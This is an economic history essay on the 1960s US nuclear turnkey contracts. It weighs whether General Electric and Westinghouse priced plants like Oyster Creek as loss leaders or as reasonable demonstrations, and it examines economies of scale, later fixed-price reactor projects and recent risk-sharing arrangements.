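General Electric's executives wanted to open a market, and some of them said so. Climateer Investing (2011), a blog, quotes one of the company's vice presidents telling *Fortune* that "this was a game of massive stakes" and that the company would end up with nothing if it did not "force the utility industry to put those stations on line". The blog calls him John Gitterick, but he was probably John McKittrick, who headed the company's strategy staff. Walker quotes a General Electric official as saying that the company would take a long time to recover what it had spent "to establish ourselves in the nuclear business".

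These remarks show that the company priced to win customers, but not that it meant to lose $600 million. Montgomery and Quirk relate a version of events in which General Electric's engineers expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but to break even over three such plants, as the work became cheaper with practice. In the usual form of this "learning curve", according to Wise, the cost of the next unit falls by perhaps 10 to 20 percent each time a manufacturer doubles the number it has built. At 20 percent, if the first of three identical plants cost $100 million, the second would cost $80 million and the third $70 million, an average of $83 million. General Electric could then have broken even on three plants at the Oyster Creek price only if the first had cost no more than about $79 million, less than half the AEC's later estimate.

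Not everyone at General Electric shared the confidence. In 1963, the year of the Oyster Creek order, Karl Cohen, whom Wise calls the company's most distinguished nuclear expert, suggested that the company solve the problems of each size of reactor before moving to the next. Many years later Cohen wrote that early comparisons with fossil fuel had rested "more on faith than on fact". Charlie Elston, a turbine engineer also speaking with hindsight, blamed executives from the appliance business who believed that a company gained a cost advantage simply by producing in volume.

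Kirkus Reviews reads Bupp and Derian similarly, as criticising manufacturers for naively believing they had found something profitable and power companies for wanting it to be true. This reading makes the argument stronger because it no longer depends on a plan to deceive, since a vendor that believes its own forecast can mislead customers just as badly.

### The AEC's estimates

The AEC could have broken the circle by publishing its own estimate, but it did not commission its first study of capital costs until March 1968, after the rush of orders had peaked. Using data from a year earlier, the study put the cost of a 1,000 MW plant at about $135 per kilowatt, less than utilities were then estimating. Montgomery and Quirk found the study seriously flawed because the analysts had worked from a poorly defined design, omitted materials, chosen an unrealistically low interest rate and assumed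 no inflation.

In June 1969 a second study raised the figure to $250, an increase of 85 percent. Part of the increase came from higher wages, prices and interest rates. The rest came from describing the plant more fully, including additional safety systems, so the old figure had been too low even when it was made. A third study, in January 1971, raised the figure to $350. It cited new safety and environmental requirements and allowed an extra year for construction.

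The AEC's first estimate fits Bupp and Derian's picture of an agency that endorsed what the industry already believed. The later two fit it less well because they were higher than the utilities' own. Utilities expected plants ordered in 1969 to cost about $205 per kilowatt, compared with the AEC's $250, and their estimates for 1971 averaged about $300, compared with the AEC's $350. The official forecast was still lower than what many of the plants eventually cost.

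### The warnings utilities had

General Electric's withdrawal from turnkey sales in June 1966 was one warning to utilities, since the company knew more than any buyer about what the work cost and would no longer guarantee it. The vendors withdrew before they had finished any of the large turnkey plants, the first of which opened in 1968. WISE International gets this order wrong when it describes vendors changing their terms after delivering a few loss leaders. The vendors had already seen enough of the construction costs to stop, while utilities had little information beyond the vendors' quotations.

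More explicit evidence came within months, in General Electric's annual report for 1966. The company told shareholders that construction costs had "risen very sharply" above the levels it had assumed when it took on most of the turnkey projects, and that it would lose more money completing them. It also said that "earlier commitments made to win customer acceptance" were still affecting its earnings. General Electric was blaming events after it had set its prices, but also admitting that it had set them with something other than cost in mind. Both explanations were probably true. A year later the company reported that the turnkey orders had been a major factor in keeping its nuclear business unprofitable.

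In April 1967 Stephen Dunn, president of the National Coal Association, said the annual report showed that coal was more competitive than turnkey prices implied. He was right, but utilities had reason to discount his claim because his members sold coal and their industry had been attacking government support for nuclear power since at least 1964. Utilities still ordered more reactors in 1967 than in 1966.

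Their own figures gave them little cause for alarm. The January 1967 estimate of $122 per kilowatt for non-turnkey plants ordered in 1966 rose to $129 a year later and $141 a year after that, and each increase was small enough to look like ordinary inflation. Sporn's second study for the Joint Committee, Sporn (1968), in *Nuclear Power Economics*, covered the years from 1962 to 1967. Resources reports that by early 1969 he estimated that the quoted cost of building a 1,100 MW nuclear unit had risen by 20 percent since 1967, and the cost of generating electricity by more than 25 percent. The cost of conventional plants was also rising, but more slowly.

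These warnings weaken the simplest form of the argument, in which vendors hid their costs and deceived the utilities. Anyone who read General Electric's annual report in the spring of 1967 could see that the company was losing money at turnkey prices. AIER argues that utilities went ahead partly because regulators let them add a plant to the rate base, which in effect insured them against the risks of an experimental technology. A utility that expects to recover its costs from customers has less reason to check a vendor's figures.

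The orders of the early 1970s are harder to explain with this theory. If utilities had bought reactors only because they looked cheap, orders should have fallen as cost estimates rose. They did fall in 1968 and 1969, but between 1970 and 1972 annual orders climbed from 15 to 38 while the expected cost of a new plant nearly doubled, from about $220 to $420 per kilowatt. Montgomery and Quirk attribute this second wave to air-quality rules and the rising cost of coal and coal plants. Bupp and Derian could answer that buyers were still relying on cost estimates, since most of the plants ordered in 1966 and 1967 had yet to open, but by 1972 those estimates were more than three times the Oyster Creek price.

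## The view that the turnkey plants were a reasonable investment

By the early 1970s, utilities ordering reactors could no longer have mistaken the Oyster Creek price for the cost of a plant. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that these buyers had sound reasons for ordering, and that the vendors' losses on the turnkey plants had achieved something useful. They treat those plants as demonstration projects that General Electric and Westinghouse paid for because the government would not. Once large reactors looked workable, the two companies returned the risk of rising costs to the utilities, which had always carried it for other power stations.

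Montgomery and Quirk developed this argument with H. Stuart Burness. The three circulated it in 1977 as "a case study in risk-sharing arrangements involving regulated firms", and *Land Economics* published it in 1980. Montgomery and Quirk explain the reasoning at length in their 1978 report. They assume that vendors and utilities mostly chose whatever looked most profitable on the best data they had, and they judge those choices by that data rather than by hindsight. They admit that they "can of course only speculate" about the motives behind the turnkey contracts.

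### Technological risk and cost risk

Montgomery and Quirk's argument depends on separating two risks that a utility faced in 1963. Technological risk is the chance that a large reactor will not work as designed, for example because it never reaches full power or keeps breaking down. Cost risk is the chance that a reactor that works will cost more than expected because wages, interest rates or licensing requirements have changed.

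The vendors had the most to gain from finding out whether large reactors would run well. If one utility paid for the first and it ran well, every other utility would learn the result without paying, and a vendor could use it to sell more reactors. Montgomery and Quirk argue that General Electric and Westinghouse could expect to capture the "rents" from a successful demonstration, meaning the extra profit that goes to a company with few competitors. In *Can Nuclear Power Compete?*, Rothwell (1992) notes that companies often spend too little on research because others can use the results, but argues that a reactor manufacturer should be able to recover its development costs through sales because the market was so small, with only about fifty utilities buying reactors.

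Utilities were better able than vendors to bear the risk of cost overruns. A regulated monopoly could ask for higher rates when a plant ran over budget, while a vendor competing with coal plants and other vendors could not raise its prices so easily. A vendor that kept selling at fixed prices would eventually have to add a premium, as an insurer does. Suppose a plant will probably cost $100 million but has a one-in-four chance of costing $160 million. Its average cost is $115 million, so the vendor must charge at least that, plus a premium for the risk that several plants run over budget together. Without the guarantee, the utility would also pay $115 million on average. The premium would buy only certainty, which is worth little to a company that can pass an overrun on to its customers. Montgomery and Quirk say this is why turnkey contracts were rare in the history of American utilities,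 and they interpret the withdrawal of 1966 as a return to normal practice.

The arrangement was cheap for the two companies that signed the contract partly because consumers bore some of the cost. Finon and Roques (2008) point out in *Financing arrangements and industrial organisation for new nuclear build in electricity markets* that under the old regulated system, consumers rather than investors bore many of the risks of construction cost, plant performance and fuel prices. Montgomery and Quirk show why a utility would accept cost risk, but not that its customers were well served.

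Utilities could not count on their customers to cover their costs forever, either. In March 1973 a Georgia utility deferred two reactors after regulators refused it a rate increase. Rothwell writes that by the end of the decade state commissions had begun to deny such increases more generally and were often disallowing spending they judged imprudent.

### What a fixed price does to the builder

A builder with a fixed price has a reason to save money in ways the buyer would not choose. Suppose the vendor can install a pump that costs $1 million less than the best one but needs $200,000 a year more in maintenance. At the 14 percent annual charge used earlier, the extra $1 million for the best pump would cost the utility $140,000 a year, which is less than the added maintenance, so the utility would want the best pump. But the vendor keeps the $1 million if it installs the cheaper one, and the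 utility pays for the maintenance.

Economists call this moral hazard, in which one party makes a choice and another bears the consequences. It arises in turnkey contracts because they guarantee the cost of the plant but not of the electricity. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that a utility might sensibly prefer an ordinary contract even if the plant cost more to build.

The first two large turnkey plants, Connecticut Yankee and San Onofre, compared well with coal plants. Both opened in 1968, and from 1969 to 1974 they produced about 70 percent of their maximum output, compared with about 55 percent for coal plants of the same age. In 1974 they cost 0.27 cents per kilowatt-hour to operate, less than half the 0.59 cents for coal. But Westinghouse had priced both plants before General Electric's Oyster Creek bid, when it had less need to economise.

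Another weakness of fixed prices, according to Rothwell, was that no contract could account for future changes in the safety rules. After the turnkey years, utilities used cost-plus contracts, which reimburse the builder's spending and add a fee, because nobody could fully specify reactors that kept changing and growing. Rothwell thought fixed prices could return only if the government approved standard designs in advance.

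### How much the vendors had demonstrated by 1966

Even if the turnkey plants were demonstrations, they had shown little by the time the vendors stopped paying for them. At the end of 1966 the country had ten commercial reactors with a combined capacity of 992 MW, less than that of a single unit at Browns Ferry. San Onofre did not reach full power until December 1967, according to Invention & Technology. Montgomery and Quirk say that reports of construction progress at San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee reassured utilities. Such reports could show that a company could build a large reactor, but not that the reactor would run well.

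Competitors also benefited from the turnkey vendors' investment. Babcock and Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, which gained the most when turnkey sales ended, both sold pressurized-water reactors, the type Westinghouse had spent heavily to prove.

General Electric sold 22 reactors on ordinary terms from 1966 through 1968. To recover an estimated turnkey loss of $608 million from those sales alone, it would have needed a profit of about $28 million on each reactor. Utilities at the time expected an entire 1,000 MW plant to cost about $150 million. Profits from later orders, turbines and fuel could also have helped cover the loss. In 1970, according to Wise, the nuclear business was still losing money, although the company called the turnkey programme a success because it had started a market.

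Wise also gives a reason to doubt that General Electric was organised to make a long-term investment. Three of the company's management consultants later said that the general managers of its product departments earned bonuses based on the previous year's results. Many in the company thought it foolhardy to stay in one job for more than three years. A manager could therefore take credit for winning a reactor order and move on before the costs came in. Fred Borch, the new chief executive who decided to make nuclear power profitable, took a longer view, but he relied on estimates from people below him.

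### Costs that rose after the sales had stopped

Montgomery and Quirk object to the loss-leader account mainly because the problems Westinghouse blamed for its turnkey overruns became serious only after the vendors had stopped offering turnkey contracts. Westinghouse told the RAND analyst William Mooz that its plants had run over budget because of rising labour costs, falling labour productivity, higher licensing costs and the birth of the environmental movement. Labour costs had grown by about 5 percent a year before 1967 and by 30 percent a year afterwards. Montgomery and Quirk found no evidence that the vendors had foreseen these problems any better than the utilities had. On this reading, General Electric and Westinghouse made defensible bids and were then unlucky. RAND's *Development and Commercialization of the Light Water Reactor, 1946-1976* similarly describes the reactor's prospects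 as dominated by events that nobody foresaw when commercial sales began.

Bad luck after 1966 cannot explain why the vendors stopped offering turnkey contracts in June of that year. According to General Electric's 1966 annual report, part of the overrun came before the shocks on Westinghouse's list.

The 30 percent figure also calls for caution, because it comes from a company explaining its own losses. At that rate, labour costs would almost triple in four years. Montgomery and Quirk's table shows construction prices across the economy rising by only about 20 percent between 1967 and 1971. They plausibly argue that shortages made the costs of labour and materials for nuclear plants rise faster, but general inflation falls far short of explaining the gap between Oyster Creek's price and its estimated cost.

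Sporn had suggested a middle position in August 1964, when he told the magazine *Electrical World* that competition might lead a manufacturer to accept more uncertainty behind a turnkey price "than might be tolerable repeatedly". A company might reasonably take such a gamble once, but General Electric took it on seven reactors before it had finished the first.

### Could three plants have paid for themselves?

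The three-plant plan that Montgomery and Quirk describe, following Mooz, relied on costs falling with practice. If each doubling of the number built cuts the cost of the next plant by 20 percent, the cost of plant number *n* is:

cost of plant *n* = cost of first plant × *n*^(−0.32)

The average cost of three plants would then be 83 percent of the first plant's cost, so at the Oyster Creek price General Electric would break even if the first cost $79 million. It would lose $13 million on the first plant, then make about $3 million on the second and about $10 million on the third. Losing $13 million to open a new market would have been an ordinary business risk for a company of General Electric's size.

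But Jersey Central reported a cost of $91 million for Oyster Creek, 54 percent of the $170 million that the AEC later estimated the plant had cost to build. To break even over three plants at that ratio, General Electric would have had to cut costs by about 61 percent with each doubling of the number built, to $66 million for the second plant and $37 million for the third. With the 20 percent reduction per doubling, the company would have needed 19 plants to break even.

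This calculation uses actual costs, so it evaluates the outcome rather than the plan. General Electric did not have the $170 million figure in 1963.

The AEC's estimate may also be too high. A Westinghouse executive told Mooz that San Onofre "made a good profit" and that Connecticut Yankee made a modest one, but the AEC's estimates imply that Westinghouse lost $91 million on the two plants. The government subsidy could explain some of the difference. If the executive was right and the subsidy is ignored, the AEC's study overstated the cost of San Onofre by at least 35 percent and that of Connecticut Yankee by at least 62 percent.

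The three-plant plan still fails if the Oyster Creek estimate is reduced by the first of these margins, to $126 million, but succeeds if it is reduced by the second, to $105 million. However, an error as large as the second across all 13 plants would shrink the vendors' combined loss to less than $200 million, whereas executives indicated in letters to Mooz that it was about $1 billion. The plan therefore probably fell far short, but the size of the shortfall depends on a cost model that its own users distrusted.

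Learning also requires a builder to repeat roughly the same job. General Electric's next orders included units of 810 MW, and Wise concludes that the learning curve was negative, with larger overruns on the later, bigger projects. When the company gave up turnkey contracts, it also stopped managing construction, so it lost much of its chance to learn from the part of the work that had gone over budget.

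### Why utilities ordered without a guarantee

Montgomery and Quirk argue that a nuclear plant could be worth buying even if its electricity cost slightly more than a coal plant's. Some of their reasons are specific to nuclear power, and others would have increased orders for any kind of large power station.

By the end of the turnkey years, the cost of building a coal plant was rising by 15 percent or more a year, according to Montgomery and Quirk. By their figures, completed coal plants averaged $117 per kilowatt in 1968 and $157 in 1970, a similar rate of increase. Utilities also expected coal to become more expensive, and a 1969 mine safety law soon raised its price. Even if a utility's estimate for a reactor had risen by a fifth, nuclear power might still be as competitive with coal as before.

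**Air pollution.** Most coal plants of the time burned high-sulphur coal. Equipment to clean the exhaust gases existed but was expensive, and Invention & Technology notes that it did not become compulsory until 1977. A utility that chose a reactor in 1966 was protecting itself against a possible rule, and it hoped for fewer arguments over where to put the plant.

A company that already burned coal, oil or gas could diversify by buying a reactor, which would limit the damage from a shortage or a jump in fuel prices. This benefit is easy to underrate because it appears only when something goes wrong. In 1974, after a coal strike and the oil embargo, the spot price of coal rose by 300 percent.

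The 1965 blackout exposed a shortage of spare capacity, which Wise attributes to low turbine orders in the 1950s. Links between companies also made very large units practical. A utility that depends on one 1,000 MW reactor needs 1,000 MW from elsewhere when it shuts down, and neighbouring companies could share that reserve. The shortage and the links both favoured big orders, but not necessarily nuclear ones. General Electric sold many small gas turbines after the blackout because it could deliver them quickly.

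**The rate base.** Economists call the incentive to overinvest under rate-of-return regulation the Averch-Johnson effect, after Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, who described it in 1962. If regulators allow a utility to earn a return *s* on its capital *K*, and raising that capital costs the company *r*, its profit is:

profit = (*s* − *r*) × *K*

As long as the allowed return, *s*, is greater than the cost of capital, *r*, the company earns more by investing more. Suppose the allowed return is 7 percent, capital costs 6 percent, and a nuclear plant costs $30 million more than a coal plant. Choosing the nuclear plant adds $300,000 a year to profit, even if the two plants produce electricity at the same total cost. The company therefore behaves as if capital were cheaper than it is and uses more of it than the least-cost plan requires. Rothwell agrees that regulation biased utilities towards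 technologies like nuclear power.

The effect is real in theory but fits the timing of the boom poorly. Utilities earned returns on a rate base throughout the 1950s but bought almost no reactors. Montgomery and Quirk respond that uncertainty about cost and technology outweighed the attraction until the turnkey plants reduced that uncertainty. The incentive should also have weakened later, as the yield on the safest corporate bonds rose from 5.5 percent in 1967 to 8.0 percent in 1970. Unless regulators raised allowed returns just as quickly, building more became less profitable shortly before the second wave of orders. The incentive also did not apply to TVA, which bought Browns Ferry, because it had no shareholders.

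Montgomery and Quirk add that early cost reports looked good, and they mention Nine Mile Point in New York State, the non-turnkey plant that opened in the same year as Oyster Creek. But at $262 per kilowatt, it cost more than any other plant completed between 1968 and 1971. Utilities that were reassured by its progress were relying on another estimate that proved too low. Here Montgomery and Quirk's account is close to Bupp and Derian's, because the utilities' other reasons made a small cost disadvantage acceptable, and they thought the disadvantage was small partly because of the turnkey prices.

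### Whether the utilities were right anyway

Looking back, Montgomery and Quirk suggest that the utilities may well have decided correctly. For plants that opened in 1972, they calculate a total cost in 1974, including capital, of 1.25 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear and 1.34 cents for coal. For plants that opened in 1973, the figures are 1.46 and 1.84 cents. They acknowledge in a footnote that the comparison leaves out the cost of any power that utilities had to buy while they waited for late reactors.

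It also covers only the reactors that utilities had finished by then. Plants that opened in 1973 cost an average of $251 per kilowatt. Those that opened in 1976, some of which had been ordered in 1966 and 1967, averaged $560. Nuclear power looked good in 1974 partly because of a fuel crisis that no buyer had foreseen. Anyone who excuses the vendors' losses because wage increases were unforeseeable cannot also cite an unforeseeable rise in coal prices as proof that the utilities chose well.

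### Fixed-price reactors since 2003

Buyers have obtained fixed or partly fixed prices for several later reactors. The figures in the table are rounded and not adjusted for inflation, and only some include the owner's financing costs.

| Project | Expected cost at contract | Outcome | Who bore the extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland (one reactor) | €3 billion, 2003 | €11 billion, opened 2023 | Mostly the vendor and the French state |
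| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | $14 billion, 2008 | Nearly $35 billion, opened 2023 and 2024 | Customers, the owners and the vendor's parent |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3, South Carolina | $10 billion, 2008 | Abandoned in 2017 after about $9 billion | Customers, the owners and the vendor's parent |
| Barakah, United Arab Emirates (four reactors) | $20 billion, 2009 | $24 billion to $32 billion, opened 2021 to 2024 | Mostly the state-backed owner |

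Olkiluoto 3 is the closest parallel to Oyster Creek. The French company Areva, with Siemens, sold the first example of a new 1,600 MW design at a fixed price, hoping for more orders. The plant opened 14 years late. The buyer, a company owned mainly by Finnish industry and municipal utilities, covered a little over half of the final cost. Areva's losses on the project contributed to its financial collapse, and in 2017 the French government put €4.5 billion into the company and arranged for the state-controlled utility EDF to take over its reactor business. As Montgomery and Quirk's theory would predict, the vendor paid for the demonstration, but unlike General Electric, Areva got no rush of orders in return. Finon and Roques had argued in 2008 that the first new reactors in competitive electricity markets would probably need governments, consumers and vendors to take on much of the risk. In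 Finland's case, much of it fell on French taxpayers.

In the United States, Westinghouse, by then owned by Toshiba, agreed in 2008 to build two reactors at Vogtle and two at V.C. Summer. The original contracts fixed only part of the price. In 2015 Westinghouse accepted more of the risk, and the following year the owners of Summer used an option to fix most of the remaining cost. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Toshiba settled its guarantees by paying about $3.7 billion to the owners of Vogtle and $2.2 billion to the owners of Summer, far less than the overruns. A fixed price protects the buyer only while the seller can cover the losses, as General Electric and Westinghouse could in the 1960s because they had large profitable businesses outside nuclear power.

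The regulated utilities then passed costs to their customers, much as Montgomery and Quirk would expect. South Carolina had allowed its utility to charge customers for the Summer reactors during construction. Cooper (2013), in *Public Risk, Private Profit*, argued four years before the owners abandoned Summer that this system put the risk on customers and encouraged the utility to act imprudently. Customers kept paying for the plant after work stopped. At Vogtle, regulators let Georgia Power recover most of its share of the cost, but its shareholders absorbed more than $2 billion.

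Both projects also met Rothwell's condition for fixed prices, since the NRC had certified the reactor design before full construction began. Certification removed some regulatory uncertainty, but it did not give the builders finished construction drawings, experienced suppliers or practised crews.

Barakah had the best result. A consortium led by the Korean utility KEPCO sold four reactors of a design that Korean companies were already building at home. The work finished about four years late, and in 2025 KEPCO's subsidiary KHNP took its parent to arbitration over roughly $1 billion in extra costs. Still, the price held far better than in Finland or the United States. Montgomery and Quirk thought vendors should carry the risk while a technology was new and utilities should assume it once the technology was proven. Barakah suggests that vendors are best able to honour a fixed price when they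 are building a familiar design, but under Montgomery and Quirk's theory, that is when buyers have the least reason to ask for one.

### Recent ways of dividing the risk

Contracts and financing decisions from 2025 divide the risk in several ways. In June the Czech state-backed project company at Dukovany signed a contract with KHNP for two reactors at about 400 billion koruna (about $18 billion). KHNP carries much of the construction risk, and the state is lending the money.

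Britain has moved the other way. FTI Consulting's *New Regulatory Frameworks Supporting Nuclear Plant Financing* contrasts the country's two methods. At Hinkley Point C, the government guaranteed a price for the electricity and left EDF and its partner to absorb construction overruns. For Sizewell C, given final approval in July 2025 at an estimated £38 billion, consumers pay through their bills during construction. Investors share overruns with consumers up to a ceiling, beyond which the government must decide whether to put in more money. This resembles the American rate base of the 1960s, except that the contract sets out customers' exposure in advance.

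Ontario Power Generation, a public company, won approval in May 2025 to build the first of four 300 MW reactors at Darlington. General Electric's former nuclear business designed the reactor. The owner, designer and builders work under a shared agreement instead of a turnkey contract.

*Financing the Nuclear Future* reports that no US utility has been willing to order another large reactor after seeing the cost of Vogtle, not even Georgia Power, which now has the most experience. It proposes that private infrastructure funds own projects during construction and carry the risk until the plants are ready. The funds would want to be paid for this, and Montgomery and Quirk thought utilities would refuse to pay that premium. Federal policy has so far relied more on public money. In January 2026, AIER listed loan guarantees and direct investment among the government's methods.

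### The records that would settle the vendors' intentions

General Electric's internal estimate of Oyster Creek's cost would indicate what the company intended in 1963. An estimate close to $66 million would suggest an honest mistake. One near $79 million would fit the three-plant plan, and one well above $100 million would mean the company had knowingly sold the plant at a heavy loss. The most useful documents would be the worksheets behind the bid, the papers Borch relied on when he approved it, and any memorandum explaining the decision to stop turnkey sales in June 1966.

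Wise cites interviews with Karl Cohen, Charlie Elston and James Young, a former head of the nuclear department, along with a 1965 memorandum to Borch on the company's growth. Much of this material is in a museum in Schenectady. The interviews date from 1977 to 1986, when everyone involved knew how the contracts had ended, and Wise quotes no internal cost estimate from the time of the bid. For Westinghouse, the best evidence would be its cost estimates for Connecticut Yankee, which it sold before General Electric cut the going price, and Ginna, which it sold afterwards. If Westinghouse expected a profit on Connecticut Yankee and a loss on Ginna, it was matching General Electric's lower prices to keep its place in the market.

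## Building plants several times larger than any in operation

General Electric expected later plants to cost less per kilowatt than Oyster Creek because they would be larger. In 1966 it sold TVA reactors of 1,065 MW each, when the largest commercial plant running in the United States produced about 265 MW.

### The scaling rule

Engineers estimate the saving from size with a simple rule:

cost of larger plant = cost of smaller plant × (larger capacity ÷ smaller capacity)^*n*

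If the exponent *n* is below 1, total cost rises more slowly than capacity. *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics* (Phung, 1987) gives the physical reason, which is that a vessel's cost depends mainly on its surface area, while its capacity depends on its volume. Doubling a tank's volume without changing its shape adds only 59 percent to its surface area, which gives an exponent of about 0.67. General Electric's turnkey offers of September 1964 implied almost the same exponent.

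Suppose the exponent is 0.7. Each Browns Ferry reactor had 2.07 times the capacity of Oyster Creek (1,065 MW against 515 MW), and 2.07 to the power of 0.7 is 1.66, so each should cost 66 percent more. Oyster Creek's price was $66 million, which puts a Browns Ferry unit at about $110 million, or $103 per kilowatt instead of $128, a reduction of 20 percent.

By the same rule, a 200 MW plant would have cost about $170 per kilowatt, more than even an expensive coal plant, so vendors could not keep selling plants of the size they knew. In 1961 the AEC extended its subsidies to reactors of 400 MW and above to capture the savings from size, according to Di Nucci (2019), in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*. No utility ordered a plant that large until December 1962.

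Phung warns that the rule holds only over a limited range of sizes and doubts that a single exponent could cover plants from 100 to 1,300 MW. The rule also assumes that the larger plant uses the same technology as the smaller one. As equipment grows, designers run into limits on the strength of materials and on what factories can make and transport.

### What vendors had learned from coal plants

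Manufacturers had been scaling up coal plants since the early 1950s by enlarging the components of existing units without waiting to see how those units ran, a practice called design by extrapolation. Walker notes that stronger materials and computer-assisted design helped, and that engineers left large margins for error. New base-load coal units more than doubled in size during the 1950s.

Building larger plants brought good results for a time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) concludes that economies of scale appear to have lowered the construction cost of American coal plants. General Electric found the same tendency in 305 fossil-fuel plants built between 1960 and 1972. But above 200 MW, many plants had a different design that used steam at much higher pressure, and Phung reports that these designs cost extra between 200 and 400 MW.

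By the late 1960s the largest coal units were disappointing their owners. One utility executive had hoped they would run like the older ones, but complained, "They sure as hell don't." Later research also found that larger units saved less on construction than engineers had assumed. The University of Tennessee's 1986 study *Power plant economy of scale and cost trends* put the exponent relating a coal unit's cost to its size at 0.93, meaning that doubling the size would cut the cost per kilowatt by only 5 percent.

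Reactor vendors were increasing plant size in larger steps than the makers of conventional plants had, and with less experience. Even the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which wanted nuclear power to grow quickly, worried about a "far greater extrapolation in capacity" than manufacturers had ever made in one step with conventional plants.

### Orders ran ahead of experience

Reactor designs grew from 500 to 800 to 1,000 MW in about three years, while most operating experience still came from units of 200 MW or less. Between the order for Oyster Creek in 1963 and its opening in 1969, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 MW.

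The average reactor ordered in 1968 was 926 MW, while the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year was 200 MW, according to figures from Bupp and Derian cited in Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). If Indian Point (265 MW) is counted, the average order was still three and a half times the size of the largest plant with a year of operation.

Utilities had expected to learn from the new plants sooner, but they underestimated how long construction would take. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, a 1986 report by the federal Energy Information Administration, compared forecast and actual building times. For 11 plants begun in 1966 and 1967, owners forecast an average of 52 months from the start of site work to commercial operation. The actual average was 91 months. When the plants were half finished, the forecast had risen only to 65 months.

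Karl Cohen suggested that General Electric solve the problems of each plant size before moving to the next. This would have let experience guide each order, but it would have been very slow. Suppose vendors had waited for one year of results from Oyster Creek before selling an 800 MW plant, then spent seven and a half years building that plant and another year running it. They would not have sold a 1,000 MW plant until about 1979, when demand would have nearly tripled since 1963 if it had kept growing by 7 percent a year. Vendors could have compromised, for example by building several 500 MW plants while waiting for results, but each buyer would have had to give up the savings that vendors were promising on larger plants.

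Some in the industry admitted to "opening-night jitters" as the first large units neared completion. The AEC's regulatory staff worried about the safety of unproven designs as well as their reliability.

### How the large plants ran

Utilities had counted on reactors producing about 80 percent of their maximum output over a year. Jersey Central's forecast for Oyster Creek used 83 percent. Louis Roddis, president of New York's Consolidated Edison, said in 1972 that most of the studies that had led utilities to choose nuclear power assumed at least 80 percent.

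The energy consultant Charles Komanoff, who often worked for opponents of nuclear power, calculated that by the middle of 1980 plants of 400 to 800 MW had averaged 66 percent of their maximum output and those over 800 MW had averaged 54 percent.

That difference was large enough to cancel most of the expected saving from size. At the 14 percent annual charge used earlier, a 515 MW plant that cost $128 per kilowatt and produced 66 percent of its maximum output would have a capital cost of 0.310 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,065 MW plant that cost $103 per kilowatt and produced 54 percent of its maximum would have a capital cost of 0.305 cents. The larger plant's capital cost is 20 percent lower per kilowatt but only 2 percent lower per kilowatt-hour.

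Size may not explain the whole gap in performance. The larger plants were generally newer, and the industry attributed some of their poor results to early faults that owners would fix. But utilities had not allowed for a long period of such faults when they compared reactors with coal.

### Whether larger plants were cheaper to build

Engineers and economists reached different answers. Engineering studies usually put the exponent for nuclear plants between 0.4 and 0.6, which implies that doubling a plant's size cuts its cost per kilowatt by 24 to 34 percent. Phung compared these with six statistical studies of actual costs: two by Mooz, and one each by Komanoff, Nieves and colleagues, Perl, and the Department of Labor. The last column of the table gives the change in cost per kilowatt that each exponent implies when size doubles.

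| Study | Nuclear units covered | Exponent | Effect of doubling size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooz (1978) | 39 | 0.7 | 19% lower |
| Mooz (1979) | 55 | 1.0 | No change |
| Nieves and colleagues (1980) | – | 0.25 | 41% lower |
| Komanoff (1981) | 46 | 0.8 | 13% lower |
| Department of Labor (1982) | – | 0.63 | 23% lower |
| Perl (1982) | 33 | 0.49 | 30% lower |

Phung concludes that most economists found only a slight saving for nuclear plants. The table shows more disagreement, since two of the six studies found savings at least as large as many engineers expected. The estimates were also unstable, as the saving Mooz found disappeared with 16 more plants in the sample.

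Much of the disagreement depends on how a study treats construction time. The Energy Information Administration separated the effect of plant size from that of construction time, using plants begun between 1966 and 1977. When two plants took equally long to build, one that was 25 percent larger cost 12 percent less per kilowatt, much as engineers had predicted. But a plant that was 25 percent larger typically took 18 percent longer to build, and the longer schedule was associated with a 22 percent higher cost per kilowatt. With both effects combined, the larger plant cost about 7 percent more per kilowatt (0.88 × 1.22 = 1.07).

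These figures exclude interest and inflation, so longer borrowing does not explain the increase. The larger plants used more labour and materials per kilowatt. The agency cautions that a long schedule was partly a sign of other troubles, such as design changes, new regulatory requirements and idle workers, so its results do not prove that building faster would have saved the money.

Interest further reduced the owner's savings from building larger plants. In Phung's calculation, the exponent for a whole plant is the average of the exponents for its parts, weighted by their shares of the cost, and financing costs rise roughly in proportion to the rest. If financing makes up 15 percent of the total, the example plant has an exponent of 0.55, and doubling its size saves 27 percent per kilowatt. If financing makes up 50 percent, as it could after long delays at high interest rates, the exponent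 is 0.76 and the saving falls to 15 percent. Phung thought the industry had passed the point of diminishing returns by the time it went beyond 1,000 MW, but expected savings from size to return if designs and regulations became more stable.

Building several reactors on one site may have been a better way to save money than building larger ones. Krautmann and Solow (1988), in *Economies of Scale in Nuclear Power Generation*, found that larger reactors were unlikely to make nuclear power cheaper, but that multi-unit plants were more efficient than single-unit plants when a utility needed a lot of power. In 2004 the Energy Information Administration listed misjudged savings from size among the generally accepted causes of rising nuclear costs. The industry still disagrees about the best size. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Right Sizing Reactors* (2026) contends that reactors of any size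 could become cheaper under the right conditions, as aircraft and modular renewable equipment have.

### The case for building big anyway

In the mid-1960s, electricity demand was growing fast enough to absorb very large plants. A utility with 5,000 MW of capacity and 7 percent annual growth needed another 350 MW every year. A 1,000 MW reactor would cover less than three years of that growth. With 200 MW units, the utility would have had to finish one about every seven months. Competition with coal also favored large reactors, because coal plants were getting larger and a small reactor could not match their costs.

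Both arguments justify large power stations better than they justify large reactors. A utility could have built two 500 MW units instead of one 1,000 MW unit. With an exponent of 0.7, the pair would have cost 23 percent more, before counting any saving from sharing a site or repeating the design. That extra cost seemed high in 1966, when utilities believed the vendors' estimates, but it seems much less so given what large reactors actually cost and how they ran.

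Long construction times also made electricity demand harder to predict. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a study for Congress, describes growth in demand over the previous decade as very low and reports that demand fell in 1982. By then some utilities were finishing large plants they had ordered to meet demand that did not develop.

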